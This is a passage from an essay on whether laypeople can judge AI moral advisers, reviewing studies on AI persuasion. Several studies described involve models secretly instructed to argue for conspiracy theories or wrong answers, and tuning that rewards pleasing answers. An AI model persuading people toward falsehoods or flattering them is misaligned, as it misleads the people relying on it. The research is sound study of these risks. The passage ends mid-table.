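Feedback also gives little help with hard cases, where informed people disagree about what a good outcome would be. Riaz objects that McGrath seems to have only these cases in mind, and that no one has argued that a check on moral expertise must cover them. That is a fair defence of moral expertise in general, but the panel has a hard case. The residents might be equally content with either contract. The creatures with the most at stake can't report back, and counting their quicker deaths as an improvement would assume the conclusion that the panel wanted to check.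 An adviser's good record on family quarrels would help only if that skill carried over to questions about insects, and the panel can't establish that it does.

#### How convincing the explanations are

Julia Driver suggested in 2013 that we can identify moral experts much as we identify art experts, by how convincing we find their explanations. Nguyen describes the kind of experience that makes this idea attractive. His narrator thinks he has seen everything in an artwork until his friend Xiu points out details he had missed, and he can then see that they matter. After this happens many times, he has reason to think she sees more than he does.

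A moral adviser can do something similar. If the residents had overlooked that the poison takes days to kill, the adviser would have helped them by mentioning it, and they can confirm the fact. The weak point is the step from one useful reminder to a convincing explanation of what the city ought to do. How convincing an explanation seems is how persuasive it is, and the panel looked for other evidence because it did not know whether the adviser's persuasiveness was a sign of soundness. Driver's test relies on the impression that an explanation is convincing, so it can be no more informative than that impression. The test may work tolerably well among acquaintances who find it hard to explain things that aren't so, but it works badly for an AI that can explain either answer.

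Rodríguez-López and Rueda, who defend the idea of AI moral experts, similarly rely on the claim that people who are not experts in reasoning can still recognise a good argument. No doubt they often can, but the difficult cases are those in which a bad argument looks just as good. Rodríguez-López and Rueda also suggest checking how often a candidate answers moral questions correctly, but on a disputed question this would require already knowing the answer.

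Lackey proposes a broader set of signs. She argues that someone who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell who explains the issues more clearly, who listens better and who is more open to their concerns. She regards reliability as only one part of what makes a good adviser. This is sensible for a hospital's ethics consultant, since a family that feels bullied may ignore even correct advice. However, a developer can make a chatbot patient, clear and attentive whether or not its conclusions are true.

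### Approval from people who should know

Other experts might vouch for the adviser, but two chatbots trained on similar text may not be independent enough for their agreement to add much. Goldman observes that a formal credential shows that a candidate has mastered the methods and knows or believes the propositions that the certifiers consider fundamental. Laypeople trust a medical licence partly because they can see patients recover. But Bina and colleagues note that track records, qualifications, reputation and expert consensus all presuppose agreement on how to measure reliability, which is missing in ethics. An AI's nearest equivalent to a licence is a high score on a set of moral questions, but on disputed questions the score measures only how often the AI agreed with whoever wrote the answer key.

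Moral philosophers are the obvious people to ask for an appraisal. In *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, Bina and colleagues surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries and found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise, though they differ about what it is. Almost 50 percent thought that philosophers have both superior analytical skills and better knowledge of what it is right to do, and almost 40 percent credited them with only the skills. These are philosophers' opinions of philosophers, so a layperson should not give them much weight.

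Lohmar gives a better reason to take philosophers seriously. Suppose an average person wondering how much to give to charity gets far more time to think, the best literature on the question, the training to assess it, and a group of equally prepared critics. It is hard to believe that none of this would make the person's answer more reliable. In *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, Andow (2015) adds that philosophers get enough feedback on their intuitions to answer some of the doubts about them.

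An AI adviser also has access to the literature and can examine a question at length. But Lohmar's argument depends on the group having no distinctive bias strong enough to cancel its advantages. He thinks such a bias is unlikely among philosophers, partly because they criticise one another. There is less reason to be confident that a single company's product is free of one.

Testers could instead examine abilities that most people agree a moral judge should have. Bina and colleagues discuss a list by G. Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu: logical competence, understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the relevant facts, willingness to revise one's opinions, empathy and avoidance of bias. The panel could check some of these without first settling the cockroach question. It could ask whether a real chance of suffering also gives weight to shrimps and bees, to see whether the adviser applies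 its principle consistently or makes an exception it can't explain. It could also reword a question to see whether the answer changes. An adviser that fails these tests deserves less trust. Passing them is only modest evidence in its favor, since two consistent and well-informed advisers may still disagree about cockroaches.

### Who trained the adviser, and for what

Laypeople can often get evidence about an expert's interests more easily than evidence about her ability. Goldman's rule is that a layperson who has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, no evidence of bias in her rival and nothing else to go on should trust the rival more. Bias can distort even a sincere opinion. For example, a witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire has a reason to give strong testimony, and this can affect what she sincerely believes.

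An AI adviser with no interests of its own can still be biased in this way, because the people who shaped it have interests. Its developer wants customers to come back. Developers often train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may give high ratings to answers that are pleasant or well written but wrong. The business that deploys the chatbot can usually add instructions that users never see. The residents would have an obvious reason to suspect an adviser supplied by the poison company, but if the city had chosen the adviser, they might forget to ask whether the city hoped for an answer that would save it money.

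A whole field can also be biased, and Goldman thinks this kind of bias matters more because it is harder for laypeople to see. One of his examples is a discipline that leaves out certain points of view and therefore misses some of the evidence. Chatbots learn mostly from what people have written, and people like cheap pest control. If this has given all the available models the same bias, comparing them will not reveal it.

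The residents can find out who made the adviser, who is paying for it and whether the developer has published any principles for its behaviour, though they can't tell from those principles how closely the training achieved them. They can also test whether the adviser's verdict depends on who is asking. In separate conversations, one resident could ask as a tenant with asthma, another as an animal rights campaigner and a third as a seller of pesticides. If the verdict changes to suit the person asking, it is poor evidence about how cockroaches should be treated. If it stays the same, the residents have some evidence that the adviser isn't simply flattering them, though it may still have a bias that affects everybody equally. These checks are among the more practical ones for laypeople because they take no moral expertise. They can reveal a reason for distrust, but an adviser with no detectable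 bias may still be mistaken.

### Whether to want a reliable adviser or good reasons

People who look for a track record assume that a reliable moral adviser would be worth having. Some philosophers doubt that laypeople should adopt moral judgments on even a reliable adviser's word. Robert Howell (2014) imagines "Google Morals", a service that gives the correct answer to any moral question. He thinks there is still something wrong with relying on it, because a belief that someone has simply looked up may have little connection with their feelings, habits and other beliefs, and so do little to make them a better person. Alison Hills (2009) argues that acting well means acting for the reasons that make the action right, which requires understanding those reasons. A panel that has learned that cockroaches deserve moral weight, but not why, will have to go back to the adviser when the city has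 a problem with rats.

David Enoch (2014) replies that our wish to work things out for ourselves may harm other people. If you follow your own judgment when you know that someone else is more likely to be right, you increase the risk of wronging somebody. In a passage that Lackey quotes, Sliwa adds that reflection can make matters worse, since people who fear they are biased may rationalise good advice away. She says advice is useful because it puts "an end to one's reflections". In *Moral Expertise, Marginalisation, & Deference*, Boey (2022) also argues against overestimating adults' ability to work out morality for themselves.

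An arithmetical argument supports following a better judge every time. Lackey describes experiments in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and the subject must predict the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75 percent of the time. Humans tend to guess green on about 75 percent of the trials. If they choose those trials at random, they are right 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski conclude that a person who has found a better judge should let that judge's verdict replace their own reasoning.

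Lackey answers that people could do better still by following the judge except when the verdict is highly doubtful, and that they need their own evidence to notice when it is. She gives the example of a trusted pastor who says that women are morally inferior to men. On a yes-or-no question, however, overruling the judge improves your record only if the judge is wrong in more than half of the cases where you do so. A person with bad moral judgment could reject the advice they most needed.

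Deferring to an equal is also less attractive than deferring to a better judge. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that this is why moral deference seems suspicious, as deferring on any subject to somebody no better placed than you does.

Enoch's and Sliwa's arguments are strong when a layperson has good grounds for thinking the adviser is more reliable. Riaz's feedback may sometimes provide those grounds for everyday advice, and then the risk to others is a good reason to defer. The panel has found nothing comparable for the cockroach question, so it has reason to ask for arguments it can assess, whether or not Hills and Howell are right about virtue.

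But a resident can receive an argument without assessing it. If the resident would object to the adviser using the same reasoning to defend the interests of lettuces, they have begun to acquire direct justification.

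## Checking whether people respond to the reasons in AI moral advice

Psychologists can test whether people weigh an AI's reasons by making the reasons worse or removing them, and seeing whether people's judgments change. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) did this in three experiments in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*.

Being convinced by an adviser's reasons is different from deferring to the adviser, much as Goldman distinguished direct from indirect justification. If the reasons convince people, AI advice should lose most of its influence without them. If people defer because the AI seems to know the answer, its influence should depend on how competent it seems.

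### Three experiments with everyday dilemmas

In one of the dilemmas, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write four sentences of advice in favor of keeping the promise and four in favor of taking the better offer.

In the first study, 189 people in the UK read six such dilemmas with advice attached. Some people got only selfish advice and others only altruistic advice. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT had written the advice and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. Participants then marked on a 100-point slider what they thought should be done. Those who had read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who had read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable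 than ChatGPT, but attributing the advice to him did not significantly change how much it influenced their answers.

In the second study, 490 people chatted with "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give either very useful advice or advice that only looked useful. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't pulling their weight, the bad version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the bad version's advice at −33 and the good version's at 38. Both versions then showed the same ready-made advice about the laptop or a used car, which participants had also judged at the start.

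The advice moved people's answers whichever version gave it. The study's statistical estimates imply that selfish advice from either version moved answers about 18 points towards the selfish option. Altruistic advice moved them 6 points the other way when it came from the good version and 11 points when it came from the bad one, but that difference could be due to chance.

People may have judged only the passage in front of them, since a reason can be good even when the adviser has just given bad advice. This result therefore doesn't yet show that people ignore reasons. To vary the passage itself, the researchers in the third study gave 663 people the good version of AdviceAI and had it always recommend the selfish option, with one of three kinds of support. They lengthened the version without reasons by restating the dilemma, so that people wouldn't be responding to length.

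| Support for selling online | Words from the laptop advice | Average shift towards the selfish option |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | "capitalize on a fair market opportunity" | about 10 points |
| No reasons | "pursue the choice where you sell the laptop for more money" | 7 points |
| Absurd reasons | "laptops are known to become sentient" | −7 points |

The absurd version, which also cited fortune-telling squirrels, pushed people towards keeping the promise. The good reasons did not move people significantly further than the bare recommendation did. The 10-point figure, which follows from the average Landes and colleagues give for the first two groups combined, suggests that good reasons may have helped a little. Individual answers varied so much that the data fit anything from no extra effect to about 7 extra points.

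Participants' own accounts didn't match their behaviour. Those who saw the good reasons were more likely than those who saw none to say that the AI's reasons had made them rethink, but their answers didn't change significantly more. Most participants said that the AI hadn't affected their answer.

### A check for obvious faults

Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether each piece of advice "seems good enough". They look for a sign that something is wrong, such as a mention of sentient laptops, and follow the recommendation if they find none. Once advice passes this check, better reasons make it little or no more influential. The researchers compare this to how people check a chatbot's computer code for obvious problems and then try it out.

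If this is right, the participants used neither of Goldman's routes, since their responses changed little when the reasons were removed or when there was evidence that the adviser was grossly incompetent.

Two things suggest that people may not be quite this indifferent to quality. First, the "good" reasons were not very good. They included a prediction that the uncle would understand the broken promise as a smart financial move. In the first study, people rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. So the third study compared mediocre reasons with none, and excellent reasons might have had more effect.

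The other is that people who read the bare recommendation could supply the missing reason themselves, since nobody needs an AI to explain why $300 is better than $200. The pest control panel couldn't do this so easily, because most residents had never thought about whether a small chance that a creature suffers means the city owes it anything. A bare instruction to care about cockroaches, which is stranger than any recommendation in these experiments, would probably have moved them less than the adviser's argument did.

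Even so, the "good enough" reading is plausible for much everyday use, and it affects how far people can trust their impression that an argument is good. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99 percent of an AI's sound arguments and 95 percent of its unsound ones pass a check for obvious faults. The likelihood ratio of passing is then 99/95, or about 1.04, so a resident who finds an argument persuasive has learned almost nothing about whether it is sound. Spotting an absurdity is much more informative, because an unsound argument is five times as likely to fail the check as a sound one. But capable models rarely give absurd reasons, so the check will seldom catch their unsound arguments.

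The experiments measured how far people moved, not whether they moved towards the truth. They show that the same model could move people in either direction on the same question, and at most one direction can be right. Participants in the third study started well towards the altruistic side, so they mostly thought the promise should be kept. If they were correct, the wrong advice in the second study moved people further than the right advice did. That may be partly because people who already lean towards one end of a slider have more room to move towards the other.

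### Advice about whether to push a stranger off a bridge

Earlier experiments found the same pattern with much higher stakes. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a large stranger off a bridge into its path, killing him. Most people think pushing him is wrong. In the switch dilemma, you can save the five by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and most people approve of diverting it.

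In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, depending on the wording. The researchers then showed these answers to Americans before asking them for their own judgments. In the footbridge case, the advice reversed the majority view, and telling people that it came from a chatbot hardly weakened its effect. Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but only 67 percent thought the other participants would have.

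The researchers could use only the 767 of 1,851 people who correctly remembered what the advice was and where it came from. This makes the sample less representative, but these participants were paying attention, so one would expect them to weigh an argument most carefully.

In a second experiment, the same team showed some people ChatGPT's recommendation about the footbridge with its supporting sentences, and showed others the recommendation alone. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl analysed answers from 1,269 people in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), published in a journal in 2026 as *Justification optional*. The table gives the percentage who then said that pushing the stranger was right.

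| Supposed source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% |

Including an argument did not measurably increase the advice's influence, although people found advice more plausible when it came with one. Krügel and colleagues think that advice relieves people of a painful choice, so they follow the advice and look for a justification afterwards. They point out that people who had followed the advice found it more plausible when they believed it came from ChatGPT rather than a moral adviser, even though the words were identical. On their account, these people knew that a chatbot has no moral authority and compensated by finding its advice more plausible.

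That explanation is ingenious, but there are others. People may have expected less of a chatbot in 2023 and been pleasantly surprised. If the researchers are even partly right, though, the panel has a further problem. A resident may feel that the adviser made a good case because they agreed with it, and then that feeling can't also be a reason to agree.

How much advice sways people depends on what it recommends. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) found across nine sacrificial dilemmas that advice to respect moral rules changed people's choices, while advice to do whatever saved more lives had little effect. This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where advice to push the stranger had a large effect. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) likewise found that people were harder to sway on some decisions, particularly those based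 on negative emotions.

Wolff also gave people conflicting advice from an AI and a human. People chose between the two based on what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, not who gave it. This is some evidence that people look at content more closely when they can't simply accept what they are told. But how helpful advice seems is again an impression, which could come from the rationalising that Krügel and colleagues describe.

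### Whether longer arguments would engage people more

The advice in most of these experiments was a few sentences long, whereas the panel's adviser talked all evening. A longer argument may get people thinking in a way that four sentences about a laptop do not, and it gives an attentive listener more chances to notice a mistake. But it also contains more claims that the listener can't check, and a tired listener may be more likely to let a claim pass unchallenged.

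In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83, to judge the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Each participant then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing a case against their answer from five perspectives, and read the case aloud. When participants judged again, 32 percent reversed their answer in the switch dilemma and 37 percent in the footbridge dilemma. In the switch dilemma, 39 percent of the older group reversed their answer, compared with 23 percent of the younger group. Across both dilemmas, the age difference in reversals fell just short of statistical significance.

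These effects are large for a single reading, but the study doesn't show that the five perspectives caused them. No group was told only that ChatGPT disagreed, and none was given the same arguments by a person. The experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer before showing them the objection and asking again, which might have made some of them doubt that answer.

In the footbridge dilemma, older people who reversed their answer had scored lower on nine of ten cognitive subtests than older people who did not. If people changed their minds because they followed a complicated argument and found it convincing, we would expect those best able to follow it to change at least as often. Tamura and colleagues suggest that some participants used the AI to spare themselves mental effort. The better reasoners may also have weighed the argument and found flaws in it. Cognitive scores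 made no significant difference among the younger people, or among the older people in the switch dilemma.

People who found the dilemma difficult were more likely to change their answer, while trust in AI made no significant difference. The AI disagreed with every participant, so its disagreement was no evidence that anyone's first answer was wrong. The researchers told participants this afterwards.

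We don't yet know whether longer advice makes people attend to the reasons in it. An experiment could settle this by giving people a long sound argument, the same argument with a serious but unobvious flaw, or a bare recommendation padded to the same length. If the sound and flawed arguments moved people equally, length would have made the advice more persuasive without making its persuasiveness a better sign of soundness. Long conversations with AI can shift beliefs on factual questions, where researchers at least know which answers are true.

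### High ratings for AI moral advice

Other researchers have asked people to rate moral advice instead of measuring whether they follow it. In the best-known comparison, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o against Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about as nuanced. Scientific American quotes the team's conclusion that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

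The word "perceived" in the paper's title matters because the researchers had no answer key for the dilemmas. A high score for correctness means that the rater thought the advice was correct. The ratings are therefore evidence that GPT-4o's advice seems good to the people who read it, and the panel is trying to establish how much weight to give that impression.

Raters may also respond to things that have little to do with the reasoning. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans compared moral evaluations by GPT-4 with evaluations by people, without being told which were which. They rated GPT-4's higher for virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes the higher ratings to style. The human evaluations came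 from university undergraduates, who may have been a weak comparison group.

Ratings aren't a reliable guide to what persuades people. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, people rated AdviceAI lower when it gave selfish advice, yet selfish advice influenced them more.

### The same question in different words

A person who rates one answer at a time can't see whether the adviser would have said the opposite if the question had been worded differently. Researchers have checked for this by rewording the questions they ask models. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave four language models and 285 Americans realistic dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models were more inclined than the people to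 recommend doing nothing. Unlike the people, the models also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse a model's recommendation. For example, if a model answers "no" to both "Should I keep my promise to my uncle?" and "Should I break it?", at least one answer is wrong.

This lets laypeople put a lower limit on an adviser's error rate without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions, each in two opposite forms, and the model contradicts itself on 20 of them. It must have given at least 20 wrong answers out of 200, or 10 percent. The true figure could be much higher, since a model can be consistently wrong.

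Later research found other irrelevant influences:

- Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".
- *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding emotional pictures or stories with no bearing on the question shifted judgments by 30 percent or more in some cases, even where the right answer was clear.
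- *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models coped fairly well with superficial changes to a story, but that their verdicts depended heavily on whose point of view it was told from.

Some of these findings are less serious than they sound. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which covers ten frontier models and 1.35 million trials, separates the verdict a model reaches from the word it uses and from the order of the options. The bias was widespread but took different forms in different models, and the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the wording or the order. A model may prefer the word "no" in a forced choice without having changed its moral view. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, similarly found that GPT-4o gave utilitarian answers to the trolley problem 99 percent of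 the time when asked whether the act is "morally permissible". It gave them much less often when the question began "Should I", because it tended to refuse to answer rather than give the opposite verdict.

In a preprint of their paper, Cheung and colleagues reported that GPT-4o was an exception to the tendency to answer "no". GPT-4o is also the model that outscored Appiah, so we can't simply assume that the highly rated adviser had this bias.

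A more worrying result is that Cheung and colleagues found both biases in the version of Llama 3.1 that its developer had tuned for use as a chatbot, but not in the version before tuning. Maier told Dolan that the tuning, which relied on what the company and its users considered good behaviour, had induced the biases. If so, people had approved the answers one by one without noticing a fault that only appears when the answers are compared. Maier also mentioned the comparison with the ethicist and said that high ratings do "not mean that their advice is actually more sound".

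### In defence of the ratings

A defender of the ratings could point out that the 1.35 million trials did not include Appiah. Human moral judgment also varies with wording, though less, and a column can also seem wiser than it is. Even if both sets of ratings measure only how good the advice seems, they give no reason to prefer the columnist.

The defender could add that laypeople are not complete novices in ethics, as Nguyen argued against Cholbi. When 900 people judge advice about a family quarrel or a broken promise, most of them have moral knowledge to draw on. If they agree that an answer is correct, that is some evidence that it is, just as it would be if a human adviser had given the answer.

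Some evidence also comes from ethics experts, who should be harder to fool than laypeople. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) repeated the comparison with Appiah using GPT-4. The raters were laypeople, business students and 17 ethics experts, most of them academics or clergy, and none of them knew who had written what. Meincke and colleagues chose dilemmas published after the model's release. They also gave it a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, which makes it harder to explain the result by style. Raters found the two sources about equally useful, and when they had to pick one, they picked the AI's advice 57 percent of the time. The experts picked it 55.5 percent of the time, and they would presumably have marked down any bad argument they noticed.

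This is the best reply, and it makes it unlikely that GPT-4's advice was full of blunders any ethicist would catch. But only 11 experts were assigned to choose between the two sources, and their preference for the AI was far from statistically significant. Moreover, they were judging usefulness, and advice can be useful to a worried reader even if its argument is unsound.

The ratings are most convincing on questions that most people already judge well, which are also the questions where a layperson least needs an adviser. On the cockroach question, the raters' own moral views are in doubt, so a high rating might only show that the adviser told them what they already believed. Meincke and colleagues compared two advisers who were both trying to give good advice. To learn how far an impression of quality can be trusted, researchers would also need ratings of advice from a model arguing as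 well as it could for the wrong answer.

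## Checking whether AI persuasion favours the truth

To compare how often an AI persuades people when it is right and when it is wrong, researchers need questions with known answers, which rules out most of the moral questions people want advice on. Researchers would learn little from easy moral questions about how people judge arguments on harder ones, such as how to treat cockroaches, because almost everybody would reject a claim like "it is fine to torment dogs" whatever the argument. The closest tests therefore use trivia, physics puzzles and conspiracy theories.

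### The same model on both sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans. The researchers asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a plot behind the Kennedy assassination, and to rate their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75. Each of these people then exchanged up to ten messages with GPT-4o, which had secret instructions to argue either for the theory or against it.

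The first experiment used GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The safeguards made little difference, and the standard version promoted a conspiracy theory just as readily. It raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when arguing against it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance.

In both experiments, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as better than the arguments against them. They also said they had learned more from the arguments for the theories, and their trust in AI rose more after those arguments. But an automated fact-checker scored the accuracy of the standard model's claims at 77 out of 100 in arguments for the theories and 89 in arguments against them. People therefore preferred the less accurate arguments, which the comparisons with Appiah could not have shown.

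They may have done so because they had picked theories they found half plausible. Costello and colleagues suggest that people found the AI more collaborative when it argued for the theory because it was then supporting their judgment rather than challenging it. But a panel member who already feels a little sorry for cockroaches might overrate the adviser's argument for the same reason.

In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the conspiracy theory, compared with 8 percent when it argued for it. Taken at face value, that is a likelihood ratio of 2, so a large change of mind would be better evidence that the AI was arguing for the truth than a small one. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because people who heard the case against a theory started at about 55 on average and had slightly more room to fall than to rise. Costello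 and colleagues say only that truth may have an advantage in producing large or lasting changes of mind, and that this needs more research.

False beliefs were also easy to correct. After the conversation, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, belief then fell by 14.6 points, ending about 3 points below where it had started.

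This is encouraging for anyone who can get such a correction, but the experimenters had told participants that they had been deceived just before they heard the counterargument. Nobody tested the reverse, in which people are told that an accurate debunking was deceptive and a second AI "corrects" it. If that worked equally well, the success of the corrections would show only that people believe the last speaker with some authority. On the cockroach question, nobody had similar authority to tell the residents that their adviser had misled them.

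### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Quiz questions have clearer answers than conspiracy theories, some of which are true. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and short-term forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The persuader argued for the right answer on about half the questions and for the wrong one on the rest. Human persuaders could earn bonuses for persuading, and quiz takers could earn them for accuracy.

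| Quiz taker's partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it was right and lowered it more when it was wrong. Claude's two accuracy figures average 68.8 percent, so people advised by an AI that was right half the time did no better than people with no adviser. They were also more confident, averaging 78.9 percent against 66.5 percent for those who worked alone.

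People still rejected the wrong answers more often than not, which is more encouraging than the conspiracy results, but this may have come mostly from what they already knew. Quiz takers working alone were 70.2 percent accurate. If shown one of the two answers at random and asked whether it was right, they would accept about 70 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, or right answers about 2.4 times as often as wrong ones. When a human persuader argued for the answer, people accepted 78.0 percent of right answers and 37.6 percent of wrong ones, about 2.1 times as often. With Claude, the figures were 82.4 and 44.9 percent, about 1.8 times as often. A person's agreement was therefore weaker evidence that an answer was right after they had heard an argument for it, and weakest when the argument came from Claude, the more persuasive arguer. These ratios are rough, partly because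 persuaders treated a recent trend as the "right" answer to each forecast.

### When people notice that an AI is wrong

Someone who can't tell whether an argument is sound might still learn over several conversations that an adviser is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* with 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same scale. Participants got about half of the questions right on their own, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant.

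In one experiment, the fifth question was one that the participant felt unsure about, and nobody was told the right answers during the experiment. The AI that had been right four times persuaded people 90 percent of the time, and the AI that had been wrong four times persuaded them 89 percent of the time. In another experiment, the fifth question was the one each participant was most confidently right about, so the AI had to argue for a wrong answer. The AI that had been right four times succeeded 38 percent of the time and the one that had been wrong four times succeeded 48 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When Jones and colleagues told people the right answer after each conversation, the figures became 67 percent for the AI that had been right and 21 percent for the one that had been wrong.

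People can therefore learn from an AI's track record, but only if someone shows it to them, which is usually impossible in ethics. More surprisingly, participants without feedback resisted many of the false claims when they heard them but did not conclude that the AI was unreliable. Similarly, a resident might reject one of the adviser's odder remarks about wasps and still trust what it says about cockroaches as much as before.

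Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which an AI's record could not affect the result, and found that the AI persuaded people who disagreed with it 81 percent of the time when it was right and 71 percent when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.14. The size of this advantage for the truth depended on how confident people had been in their own answer. The table gives the estimates from the researchers' statistical model and the ratios calculated from them.

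| Initial confidence in own answer | AI persuades when right | AI persuades when wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1.01 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 1.28 |

Confident people were hard to talk out of a right answer and easier to talk out of a wrong one. People with little confidence went along with the AI about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Most people who ask for advice are presumably in the less confident group. Confidence was also a poor guide to who was right, since 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. The researchers had picked questions that people often get wrong, so that figure may be lower in everyday life.

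One result supports Goldman's hope that watching someone argue can be informative. When the AI stated its answer without discussing it, the truth had no advantage even among confident people. Conversation seems necessary to expose the weakness of some false positions. For example, the researchers had the AI argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day will reach half its day-10 size on day 5. The right answer is day 9, because one more doubling gives the full size. The AI gave up its position in 54 percent of these conversations. But that question was exceptional, and the AI never conceded on 11 of the 30 questions.

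Jones and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the truth's advantage. The right answers were also the ones the model would have given if asked neutrally, so it may argue better for its own answers. If so, the advantage would disappear when the model is wrong, which is when listeners most need to notice the error.

### Winning by volume

Studies of political persuasion can't measure how often an AI persuades people when it is right, because most policy questions have no established correct answer. Lin and colleagues showed in 2025 that conversations with AI can shift which candidates voters prefer, but no fact-checker can determine which candidate is correct. Researchers can still check the factual claims a model makes in these conversations, which helps explain why AI arguments persuade people.

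Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 models argue with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Of the eight sets of instructions they compared, telling a model to give lots of facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and other well-known techniques were less effective. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of values the listener already holds, did worse than only telling the model to be persuasive.

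The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would persuade a person most, and used it to choose the AI's replies. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

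The study by Hackenburg and colleagues does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. When they told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, after accounting for how many claims a model made, they found no evidence that a larger number of false ones made it more persuasive. More likely, persuasive models make many claims, and a model that makes many claims gets more of them wrong.

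If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, then being persuaded is no sign that the claims were true. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

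#### How far ahead of people AI is

The 2026 study mainly compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Each persuader, human or AI, had a text conversation with a member of the public about a UK policy. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best and researched them for about eight hours.

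| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
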